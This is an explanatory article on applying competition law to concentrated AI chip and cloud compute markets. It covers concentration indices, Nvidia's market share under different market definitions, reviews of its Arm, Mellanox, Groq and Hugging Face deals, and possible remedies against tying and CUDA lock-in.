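# Antitrust remedies for concentration in AI chip and cloud compute markets

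## The AI compute supply chain and the case for applying competition law to it

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries, limits how firms may use market power, which is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that profits fall. In the technology industry, authorities have mostly applied it to online platforms, advertising and data. A smaller literature covers its application to compute, meaning the processors, memory, networking and software that developers use at industrial scale to train and run AI models. A few firms supply most of it, and some steps of production have only one supplier. Possible remedies include blocking a merger or attaching conditions to it, forbidding a dominant firm certain conduct, making it give rivals access to something it controls, and breaking it up.

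In *Compute and Antitrust*, a 2022 article for the legal website Verfassungsblog, Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued that authorities had paid too little attention to AI hardware and should use these powers on it.

### From chip design to model training

Belfield and Hua split the supply chain into five steps: design, fabrication, packaging (with assembly and testing), cloud computing, and training large models.

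Nvidia works at the first step, designing AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations) and leaving their manufacture to others. Its accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made to draw images on screens but turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. AMD sells competing GPUs. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres; Google's are called TPUs. Chip designers license ready-made circuit designs from firms such as Arm and need specialised design software. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at every layer of the industry and found that three firms held 74% of the market for that software.

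TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates the chips. In 2022, Belfield and Hua judged that only Intel, Samsung and TSMC could make advanced chips, and that only TSMC could make the most advanced ones. A new factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to build. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

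Packaging joins the finished processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, so it is the main supplier at two consecutive steps, fabrication and packaging.

Many AI developers own little of the finished hardware and rent it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that many labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on hyperscalers for compute. Google designs chips, rents out compute and trains models that compete with those of its cloud customers, so it operates at three of the five steps. A firm in that position may have a motive for foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input.

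### The argument of Belfield and Hua

Their first premise is that compute is a key input to AI. The training compute of the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2021, and one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often seen as the start of the modern AI boom. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, likewise named computing power, data and talent as the main costs of training. They also expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and each later use costs little.

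The premise has held up better than that forecast. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Yet the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) describes leadership in models as highly contested, with firms staying at the frontier for only a few months. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Akimitsu found in July 2026 that the largest provider had 19% of usage. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, but its figures are consistent with the OECD's finding. Compute has become too expensive for most universities and small companies to train frontier models, but enough rich competitors remain to keep the model market open.

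The second premise is that a few firms supply compute and that barriers to entry are high. Belfield and Hua pointed to the cost of chip factories, and to the land, energy, cooling, racks, networking equipment and expert staff a company must pay for if it wants its own data centre instead of rented capacity.

Their third premise is that competition law is easier to enforce against compute than against data or talent. A regulator can count chips and data centres, and researchers understand fairly well how the amount of compute affects a model's performance. The quantity of data means little without knowing how unusual and recent the data are and what uses people have consented to. An authority that orders a company to hand its data to rivals may also run into privacy law, and employees whom it transfers to another company can resign. Hardware raises neither problem, and a court can order its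 sale. This reasoning fits physical equipment best, because power that rests on software or contracts is harder to measure or transfer.

Competition law, in Belfield and Hua's account, has four branches that could apply:

- Merger control lets an authority review acquisitions that may reduce competition. Nvidia's abandoned bid for Arm came under this branch.
- Rules on abuse of dominance bind firms whose market power is large and lasting. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Amazon's cloud business at the time, and Belfield and Hua expected it to examine exclusivity incentives, self-preferencing and tying, which means making the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another.
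- Rules on anti-competitive agreements forbid cartels, and they also reach well-meant cooperation. If chipmakers agreed on common security features for accelerators and drafted the agreement badly, they could exclude new entrants.
- State aid rules, a feature of European Union law, restrict subsidies that favour particular firms. The European Chips Act of 2022 adapted them so that governments could cover the funding gap of a chip factory, provided the aid was necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

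A workshop version with an anonymous second author followed after the release of ChatGPT. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, added generative AI to the first premise, noting that GPT-4 may have cost $100 million in compute alone, compared with perhaps $17 million for PaLM, the Google model in the 2022 article. The paper described the "compute partnerships" between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Google, and warned that these could extend the dominance of large technology companies into new markets. Developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) might also become gatekeepers, since thousands of applications rely on continued access to their systems.

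The workshop version also gave examples of remedies, which the original lacked. A court might split a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality, or oblige a firm to give competitors access to chips or manufacturing equipment. Belfield analysed the Nvidia–Arm case at some length and advised regulators to consider compute's role in AI both when choosing which cases to pursue and within each case.

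The complaint of neglect was fair in 2022 but is less fair now. In December 2025 the OECD's Competition Committee held a session on chips, data centres and cloud services, for which its staff wrote *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025).

### Measuring concentration

The second premise is the easiest to put into numbers. Economists and authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

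HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a firm's share in per cent. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and ten firms with 10% each give 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, so that one firm with 40% adds as much as sixteen firms with 10%.

Belfield and Hua reported cloud market shares of 32% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 8% for Google. The squares of these shares add up to 1,024 + 441 + 64 = 1,529. Smaller firms held the other 39%. If none of them was larger than Google, they could have added at most 305 points (four firms at 8% and one at 7%), so the full Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between 1,529 and 1,834.

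US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in their 2023 merger guidelines. The 2022 cloud market was therefore just below or barely above the threshold. When firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The agencies presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The threshold is a test for mergers, so a firm that pushes the index past it by growing without acquisitions breaks no rule by doing so.

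Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for the main layers as of July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by an index value gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is easier to picture.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
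| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, only an analysts' estimate that one firm supplies about 86%. That share alone would contribute 86² = 7,396 points. The packaging figure of 8,100 is calculated the same way, as 90². Akimitsu squares the shares of named firms and leaves out the small remainder, so these values are lower bounds.

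The cloud index is slightly lower than in 2022, although the three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63%. This could have happened because the three became more equal in size, but the two sets of shares come from different market-research firms, and the fall in the index is too small to support a conclusion. Either way, concentration is moderate in the cloud and rises steeply towards the chips and the machines that make them.

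How much a supplier's market power hurts its customers also depends on the share of their costs that it accounts for. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. Hardware is the largest part of the full cost of running AI models, so a high price for accelerators raises every developer's costs. Gallium, by contrast, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a buyer would hardly notice a price rise. But the buyer could not do without the metal, and China produces about 99% of the primary supply. Margins can also accumulate along a supply chain. Akimitsu recalls Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a series of monopolists, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than a single integrated monopolist would. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia come fairly close to such a series.

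### Drawing the market around Nvidia

Belfield and Hua's 2022 article gave shares of the GPU market as Intel 62%, Nvidia 20% and AMD 18%. Those shares produce an index of 4,568, far above the American threshold, but they make Intel the leader and Nvidia a distant second, which is inconsistent with the market described above.

The article cites Jon Peddie Research, a graphics industry research firm, as the source of its GPU chart. PC Gamer's *Nvidia increased GPU shipments this quarter while AMD and Intel both down* (2021) reported the same split from that firm for the third quarter of 2021, and noted that it covers both integrated and discrete chips. Intel's large share comes from integrated GPUs, which are graphics circuits inside a PC's main processor; discrete GPUs are separate chips. The firm's own release, *GPU shipments increase year-over-year in Q3* (Dow, 2021), confirms that the 101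 million units it counted were for personal computers. For discrete PC chips alone, the release lists Nvidia at 83% and AMD at 17%, with no entry for Intel.

Belfield and Hua used a figure for PC graphics in an argument about AI. The AI boom has barely affected that data series. Wccftech's *PC GPU Shipments Increased 2.5% In Q3 2025* reports that Intel still led with 61%, while TechSpot, citing the same research firm, reports that Nvidia had 92% of the discrete PC GPU market that quarter. The mistake weakened their case, since figures for the right market would have supported the second premise much better. The 2023 version dropped the percentages and listed the GPU makers as Intel, AMD "and most importantly NVIDIA".

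Authorities define the market more narrowly. In its decision on Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, the European Commission examined discrete GPUs for data centres separately. When it later cleared Nvidia's purchase of the software firm Run:ai, it found, according to EU Reporter, that Nvidia likely holds a dominant position in the worldwide market for those chips. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of large corporations, cites estimates that Nvidia's share of this market exceeds 90% in 2026.

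That boundary excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI includes them, converting every accelerator into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, based on the chips' specified peak speeds. Its data from January 2026 put Nvidia's share at just over 60%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still gave about three-fifths in November. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts the share at about 70% of AI chips and cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market.

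| What counts as the market | Nvidia's share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| All PC graphics chips, 2021 (PC Gamer) | 20% | 400 |
| Discrete PC graphics chips, 2021 (Dow) | 83% | 6,889 |
| Discrete data-centre GPUs, 2026 (SOMO) | over 90% | over 8,100 |
| AI chips, May 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | about 70% | about 4,900 |
| All AI compute, in-house chips included, January 2026 (Epoch AI) | over 60% | over 3,600 |

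Some of these shares are based on units and others on computing power, so they are only roughly comparable. But Nvidia's share alone puts the index above 1,800 in every AI-related market. Counting in-house chips affects how dominant Nvidia looks, but hardly affects whether the market is highly concentrated.

Competition authorities usually test a market definition by asking whether a single firm controlling every product in the market could profitably impose a small, lasting price rise, typically 5%. If too many buyers would switch to products outside the market, the definition is too narrow. A start-up that needs accelerators cannot switch to a chip that Google keeps for its own use, which is a reason to leave such chips out. But Google can respond to a rise in Nvidia's prices by building more TPUs and buying fewer GPUs, and it can rent TPUs to cloud customers. The distinction between chips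 kept in-house and chips sold to others is also fading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that outside customers such as Anthropic are buying TPUs in 2026. A hyperscaler with its own chip programme also has an alternative that a small lab with all its software written for GPUs may lack. Switching to custom chips does not reduce dependence on TSMC, which fabricates them for all five large hyperscalers and also makes Nvidia's chips.

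The cloud index, by contrast, may cover too wide a market. It counts revenue from cloud infrastructure of every kind, including the storage and servers behind ordinary business software, whereas an AI developer needs accelerators in bulk. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and puts Google's share at about 25%. If the other four split the remaining 46 percentage points equally, the five would contribute about 1,154 points to an index of this narrower market, so it could also fall below the threshold. Ownership is an imperfect guide, though, because the owners use much of the hardware for their own models and a start-up can rent only what is left.

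### From concentration to market power

A high concentration index does not prove market power, even when the market is defined correctly. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who pointed out in 2019 that concentration can rise because competition is working and efficient firms are winning customers. Finding out why it rose takes a separate inquiry in each market. Akimitsu answers that the steps in the AI chain are narrow and have few or no substitutes, so a high index there reflects a real bottleneck that buyers cannot avoid. This is convincing for EUV lithography but less so for accelerators, where some buyers have another source and Nvidia's share could reflect better products, obstacles to switching, or both. Prices, margins, the success of new entrants and the cost of changing supplier would help distinguish these explanations. A low index does not rule out market power either,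 since a cloud company with a modest share can still have power over customers who would find it expensive to leave.

Akimitsu also concludes that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. This is plausible for Chinese gallium refining but too strong for lithography, because ASML is a Dutch company subject to European Union competition law and, as Belfield observes, mergers in these mostly global markets tend to need approval in several jurisdictions. The harder problem is that no authority can create a second maker of EUV machines by order.

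## Blocking or conditioning mergers and licensing deals

Antitrust authorities cannot create a rival to ASML, but they can stop a firm that controls one bottleneck from buying control of another. They usually do this through merger control, which lets them act before the companies combine. Nvidia's deals since 2019 are a good test of how well merger control works in compute markets.

### How a merger review works

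Companies must notify regulators of deals above certain size thresholds and wait for approval before completing them. According to the European Commission's *Mergers* (2021), a press release on Nvidia's bid for the chip-design firm Arm, the Commission generally has 25 working days for a first phase and clears the vast majority of deals after a routine review. If serious doubts remain, it opens an in-depth second phase, which in the Arm case was to last another 90 working days. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share responsibility for reviewing mergers. If they still have questions after an initial review, they issue a "second request", a large demand for documents that extends the waiting period. They have to bring a legal case to stop a deal.

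Officials build a review around a theory of harm, an account of how the deal would weaken competition. The HHI is suited to mergers between competitors, which remove a choice for customers. Deals along the compute supply chain more often join firms that do not compete. Buying a supplier does not change market shares or the HHI, so authorities look for foreclosure instead. They ask whether the merged firm could shut rivals out, whether it would profit from doing so, and how that would affect competition.

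The review ends with clearance, clearance subject to remedies, or prohibition. A structural remedy changes who owns what, for example by making the buyer sell a division. An access remedy lets competitors use a key input, and a behavioural remedy governs how the merged firm acts. Belfield notes that authorities generally like behavioural remedies least because of the cost of monitoring them.

Because a large chip deal needs approval in several jurisdictions, one refusal is usually enough to end it. In Belfield's example, Japan prohibits a merger. The companies could in theory leave their Japanese business out of the deal, but their operations serve the whole world or large regions and rarely divide that way. Merger contracts also set a "drop-dead" date after which either side may walk away, so an authority can end a deal by delaying its decision. Qualcomm gave up its purchase of the Dutch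 chipmaker NXP in 2018, after a Chinese review of about 18 months had produced no approval by the contract's deadline.

### Arm: a deal that ended before any decision

In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy the British chip designer Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. Many of Arm's licensees compete with Nvidia. The European Commission took the preliminary view that Arm had significant market power in licensing designs for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers. It feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade rivals' access to these designs in seven product areas, including data-centre CPUs, network cards, car electronics, games consoles and PCs.

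Foreclosure might have been profitable for a merged Nvidia and Arm. Suppose that refusing a rival a licence costs Arm a royalty *r* per chip, that Nvidia captures a fraction *d* of the rival's lost sales, and that Nvidia earns a margin *m* on each. Refusal is profitable when *d* × *m* exceeds *r*. With a hypothetical royalty of $5 and margin of $500, refusal is profitable if Nvidia captures more than 1% of the lost sales. An independent Arm sells no competing chips, so it would lose the royalty without gaining any sales.

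The Commission also worried that licensees might stop sharing commercially sensitive information with Arm if it belonged to a competitor, and that Nvidia might steer Arm's research towards products that made money for Nvidia, at the expense of customers in other fields.

On 6 October 2021 Nvidia offered commitments to keep Arm a neutral supplier. The Commission judged them insufficient to "clearly dismiss its serious doubts", did not ask other companies to comment on them, and opened an in-depth investigation three weeks later. It gave no detailed reasons at that stage, but its list of concerns suggests some. A contract can fix licence terms, but it is much harder to write a clause that tells Arm's engineers which designs to work on next or reassures a licensee about who reads its product plans. A rival might also take years to notice that it was getting slightly worse support than Nvidia's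 own designers.

The British government also intervened in Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm, on national security grounds, in April 2021 and ordered an in-depth inquiry that November, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's case page, *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. The FTC filed a complaint in December. Nvidia abandoned the purchase on 8 February 2022, almost three months before the British deadline and five weeks before the European one.

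No authority had issued a prohibition. This is the most encouraging of Nvidia's cases for Belfield and Hua's proposal, because several regulators identified a bottleneck and kept it independent. It is weaker evidence that the foreclosure they feared would have happened, because no authority had to prove its theory.

### Mellanox: a deal with conditions

Mellanox, an Israeli company, made the networking equipment that joins thousands of processors into one system. Nvidia announced its $6.9 billion purchase in March 2019. US authorities cleared it without conditions, as Bera reported, and the EU and Mexico approved it that December. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) was the last to approve it, on 16 April 2020, less than two months before the contract's extended deadline. The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) says SAMR took almost four months just to accept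 the filing. The companies withdrew it in February 2020, shortly before the third phase of the review expired, and filed again, which restarted the review period. Caixin Global (2020) adds that they had to resubmit documents several times.

Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete, and neither supplied the other with an essential input. SAMR worried about tying because the two companies had very high market shares and sold to the same customers.

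| Market | Leading firm | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated interconnect equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR attached seven conditions. Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy chips and networking equipment together, or give worse service, prices or software functions to those who buy them separately, according to 倪's Global Times report, *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*. It must also supply on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, keep its products compatible with those of other makers, and protect rivals' confidential information. SAMR kept two conditions secret, which Akin Gump believed the regulator had never done before.

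One clause required Nvidia to let customers stockpile up to a year's worth of equipment, which Akin Gump read as protection against tighter American export controls. Tighter controls came in October 2022, when the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers.

SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced on 15 September 2025 a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the terms of the 2020 approval. It did not specify which conditions Nvidia had allegedly breached. Chinese law, like European law, allows the authority to attach conditions to a merger and to punish a company that ignores them. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* lists fines, business restrictions and forced divestitures as possible sanctions, while Kahn (2025),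 in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*, puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, Nvidia has since attributed the findings to American export controls, which allowed it to sell only weaker products in China.

Many observers regard the case as leverage in a trade dispute. The investigation began days after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, and Lim's *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (2024) linked it to Donald Trump's coming return to office. The preliminary finding came while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid (Bloomberg Government, *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks*,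 2025).

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Nvidia did accept the conditions, and selling Chinese customers weaker chips than it sells to others gives SAMR at least an arguable claim that it broke the one on non-discrimination. The concern about tying was also legitimate, since the US Justice Department is now asking whether Nvidia ties networking equipment to chip supply. SAMR most likely has a valid legal claim and has pressed it when doing so was politically useful.

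SAMR had announced no final decision by 3 December 2026, according to the same Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The conditions' six-year term ended in April 2026, but they bind Nvidia until SAMR formally lifts them. The day before that report, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said that Nvidia had promised in 2020 not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not identify the technology, and Reuters could not establish whether this promise was one of the secret conditions. If it was, a merger remedy served industrial policy, and customers and rivals could not have known about it.

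### Groq: a licence in place of a merger

Groq, an American start-up, designed a processor for inference, which means running trained models. On 24 December 2025 it announced a non-exclusive licence of its technology to Nvidia. Its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, and Groq kept its small cloud service, GroqCloud.

Reports of the deal's price differ. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) traces the $20 billion figure to a Groq investor whom CNBC cited on the day of the announcement. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. A longform.social analysis of Nvidia's financial accounts supports the lower figure, with $13 billion in cash at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Either sum is more than double Groq's previous valuation of about $7 billion.

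The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid merger review. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), US senators argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". A week before the letter, Nvidia had announced an inference processor containing Groq's technology. Other chipmakers may still license the technology, but it will be worth less to them because the people who would have improved it now work for Nvidia. ProMarket calls the arrangement a "quasi-merger", which splits a start-up in two and shields the buyer from enforcement. Such deals have become common. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal list Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI and Google's with Windsurf as earlier examples.

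Nvidia's accounts give the senators some support. According to longform.social, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the purchase as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of the price that can't be assigned to separately identifiable assets. Accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of an assembled workforce. This does not settle the antitrust question, because accountants and competition authorities define an acquisition for different purposes, but it fits poorly with describing the deal as a licence followed by some hiring.

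In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) presents the case for Nvidia, which is that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, and engineers are free to change employers. A company spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed to promote innovation". Stanciuc objects that this defends the deal's result but doesn't answer the question about its structure. She also expects the department to struggle, because such cases usually require a change in who controls a company, and Nvidia did not gain control of Groq by taking a licence that other firms can also buy.

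Licensing and hiring deals are hard to review as mergers, but not impossible. The American merger statute also covers purchases of assets, and under the notification rules, officials must disregard a deal structure whose purpose is to avoid those rules. Britain's CMA decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, together with a licence, counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal on its merits.

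The remedy is the greater difficulty. Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal. The penalty for failing to notify a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year would cost Nvidia roughly $20 million, about 0.1% of the deal's price. Belfield and Hua's warning about remedies that depend on employees applies here, because most of the value apparently lay in Groq's staff, and no court will send them back. Authorities would have had to review the deal before it took effect, so they need a notification rule that covers large licences combined with the hiring of a start-up's leadership.

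### Hugging Face and the promise of openness

Nvidia has also been buying companies that make software for running and sharing AI. It acquired Run:ai, whose software makes fuller use of AI chips. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, which maintains open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. The European Commission cleared the Run:ai deal without conditions, despite finding that Nvidia was likely dominant in data-centre GPUs. The Justice Department has looked at both purchases, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. After AI specialists worried about access to SchedMD's software, Nvidia promised to keep it open.

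Nvidia has made a similar promise about a much larger target, Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open AI models. It announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that the site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has over 18 million developers as users. Justice Department officials have been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). At the end of October the department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge. On 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*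 (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

As in the Arm case, the theory is that a chipmaker would own a neutral resource its competitors rely on. Nvidia could disadvantage those competitors without removing anyone's models. For example, it could make sure that new models ran well on its own chips from the first day while support for AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs arrived weeks later, or it could study usage data to see which customers were trying other hardware. But Nvidia would have less control than it would have had with Arm, because anyone can copy most open models to another site, while a chipmaker that loses an Arm licence may not use the designs. Foreclosure would work only if developers stayed on the site out of habit or because everybody else was there. That is plausible with 18 million developers, but the Justice Department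 would need evidence on how readily they move.

Nvidia says that Hugging Face will remain independent and "compute-agnostic", meaning it will not favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. This is only a statement of intent, so rivals cannot enforce it and a later management could drop it. Existing open-source licences offer stronger protection because they already give every user the right to keep and modify the code. However, they do not cover the hosting service, its search rankings or the work of its engineers, where favouritism would be easiest.

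To make the promise enforceable, an authority would have to write it into a binding decision or a court-approved settlement, with penalties for breach. The terms would have to define "compute-agnostic" in a way outsiders can check. They could, for instance, require Hugging Face to give every chipmaker the same technical information on the same day, review their code contributions within the same time limit, and publish how popular models perform on each type of chip. An independent monitor with access to internal records would have to verify compliance, and rivals would need a quick way to complain, since a developer who has settled on one kind of hardware seldom switches back. The Mellanox conditions offer useful wording on discrimination in price, service and software, and on information barriers between teams. A new agreement should avoid their two mistakes by making every term public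 and specifying what happens when export controls forbid equal treatment.

Even under supervision, Nvidia would keep its incentive to favour its own chips, and the monitor would have to keep up with software that changes weekly. Blocking the purchase would be safer than supervising it if the Justice Department finds that developers could not easily leave, but a short set of public conditions would probably be enough if they could.

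## Remedies against dominant chip and cloud suppliers

Merger control does not apply to market power that a company built without acquisitions, which is how Nvidia, TSMC and ASML built most of theirs. Holding such power is lawful in itself. Under section 2 of the US Sherman Act, a plaintiff must show that a firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals. Charging high prices is not itself a violation. European law also permits dominance and forbids only its abuse, but abuse can include charging unfair prices.

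Courts look at market shares first. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was not enough. European courts presume dominance at 50% or more, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. Market definition therefore matters more here than for measuring concentration. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for discrete data-centre GPUs, which makes it dominant under either law. If the market is defined as all AI compute, its share is just over 60%, which would probably make it dominant in Europe but might not make it a monopolist in an American court.

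*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* identifies refusal to deal, exclusive dealing and tying as the conduct that most threatens new AI companies. American law is most lenient on refusal to deal, because the Supreme Court held in *Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist has no general duty to help its rivals. The authorities investigating Nvidia have concentrated on its sales practices, which gives them a stronger legal basis than refusal to deal would.

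### The American and French inquiries

The US Justice Department's examination of Nvidia's conduct began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Rivals had complained that Nvidia limited how many chips customers could get unless they also bought its other products, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US DOJ opens two antitrust probes into Nvidia*. Microsoft reportedly feared slower deliveries if it did not buy Nvidia's networking cables. ThePrint reported that investigators also asked whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they wanted AI chips from AMD or Intel.

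By October 2026, officials had widened their questions about bundling and were asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also took its networking equipment and its new Groq processors, 鲍 reports. The inquiry also covers Nvidia's stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan.

These claims remain allegations. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. DoJ launches Nvidia antitrust investigation* reports that Nvidia denies the practices and says it divides its GPUs fairly among customers. The company told Reuters it was "ensuring that customers can choose whatever solution is best for them".

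France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has not published a list of allegations, but its 2024 opinion on generative AI suggests what worries it. One concern was CUDA, the programming tools and code libraries that Nvidia has offered since 2007 and that work fully only with its own chips. A developer with years of CUDA code must rewrite and retest much of it before moving to AMD. The other concern was Nvidia's investment in specialised cloud companies, often called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that the financing Nvidia arranges to help neoclouds buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, so the financing would be suspect mainly if neoclouds promised, in writing or implicitly, not to buy from anyone else.

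Neither inquiry had produced a public finding of abuse by early December 2026. In July the French authority said its work was almost complete (Stanciuc, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026), but the case was still open at the end of October. On 4 December the authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition agencies in Paris on key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026). The latest sign of the American inquiry is a 12 November report, relayed by Seyfferth (2026) in *Semafor*, that listed it among three Justice Department matters that could affect Nvidia.

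The chip-smuggling investigations are separate from antitrust concerns about Nvidia. Prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia around the start of December about chip smuggling to China, but they are treating the company as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said in an interview for ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) that there was "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive. He was discussing chip exports, so his remark does not clear Nvidia of tying, which authorities normally pursue as a civil matter.

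### Possible remedies for Nvidia

A ban on tying fits the American allegations most closely. It would require Nvidia to sell accelerators to customers who buy their networking equipment elsewhere, on the same terms as other customers. It is easy to forbid Nvidia from refusing to sell the chip alone, but harder to forbid bundled discounts, because bundling is often legal and customers like lower prices.

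American courts have sometimes tested bundled discounts by subtracting the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition. Suppose Nvidia charges $100 million for accelerators and $20 million for networking equipment, but $108 million for both. The discount is $12 million, so the customer in effect pays $8 million for the networking equipment. If that equipment costs $10 million to make, an equally efficient networking company could win the order only at a loss, and the bundle would fail the test.

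The European Commission's case against Microsoft shows how a company can obey an order against tying without changing the market. In 2004 the Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft sold it at the same price as the full version, and hardly anyone bought it.

Nvidia could also evade the remedy because it decides who gets scarce chips first. It could charge every customer the same price but deliver sooner to those who also bought its networking equipment. A price test would not detect this, but delivery records might. An authority could take all orders from one quarter, compare waiting times for customers with and without Nvidia networking, and adjust for the date, size and type of order. A lasting gap would be strong evidence of a breach, unless Nvidia could show a technical reason for it. The remedy should therefore require Nvidia to hand over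 its order book at regular intervals.

Opening CUDA would make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to those of other companies. The mildest version would remove a clause in Nvidia's licence that forbids users from translating the output of its tools to run on other companies' chips. A stronger version would require Nvidia to publish its software interfaces in full, at the same time as its own engineers receive them, so that AMD and others could write compatible software.

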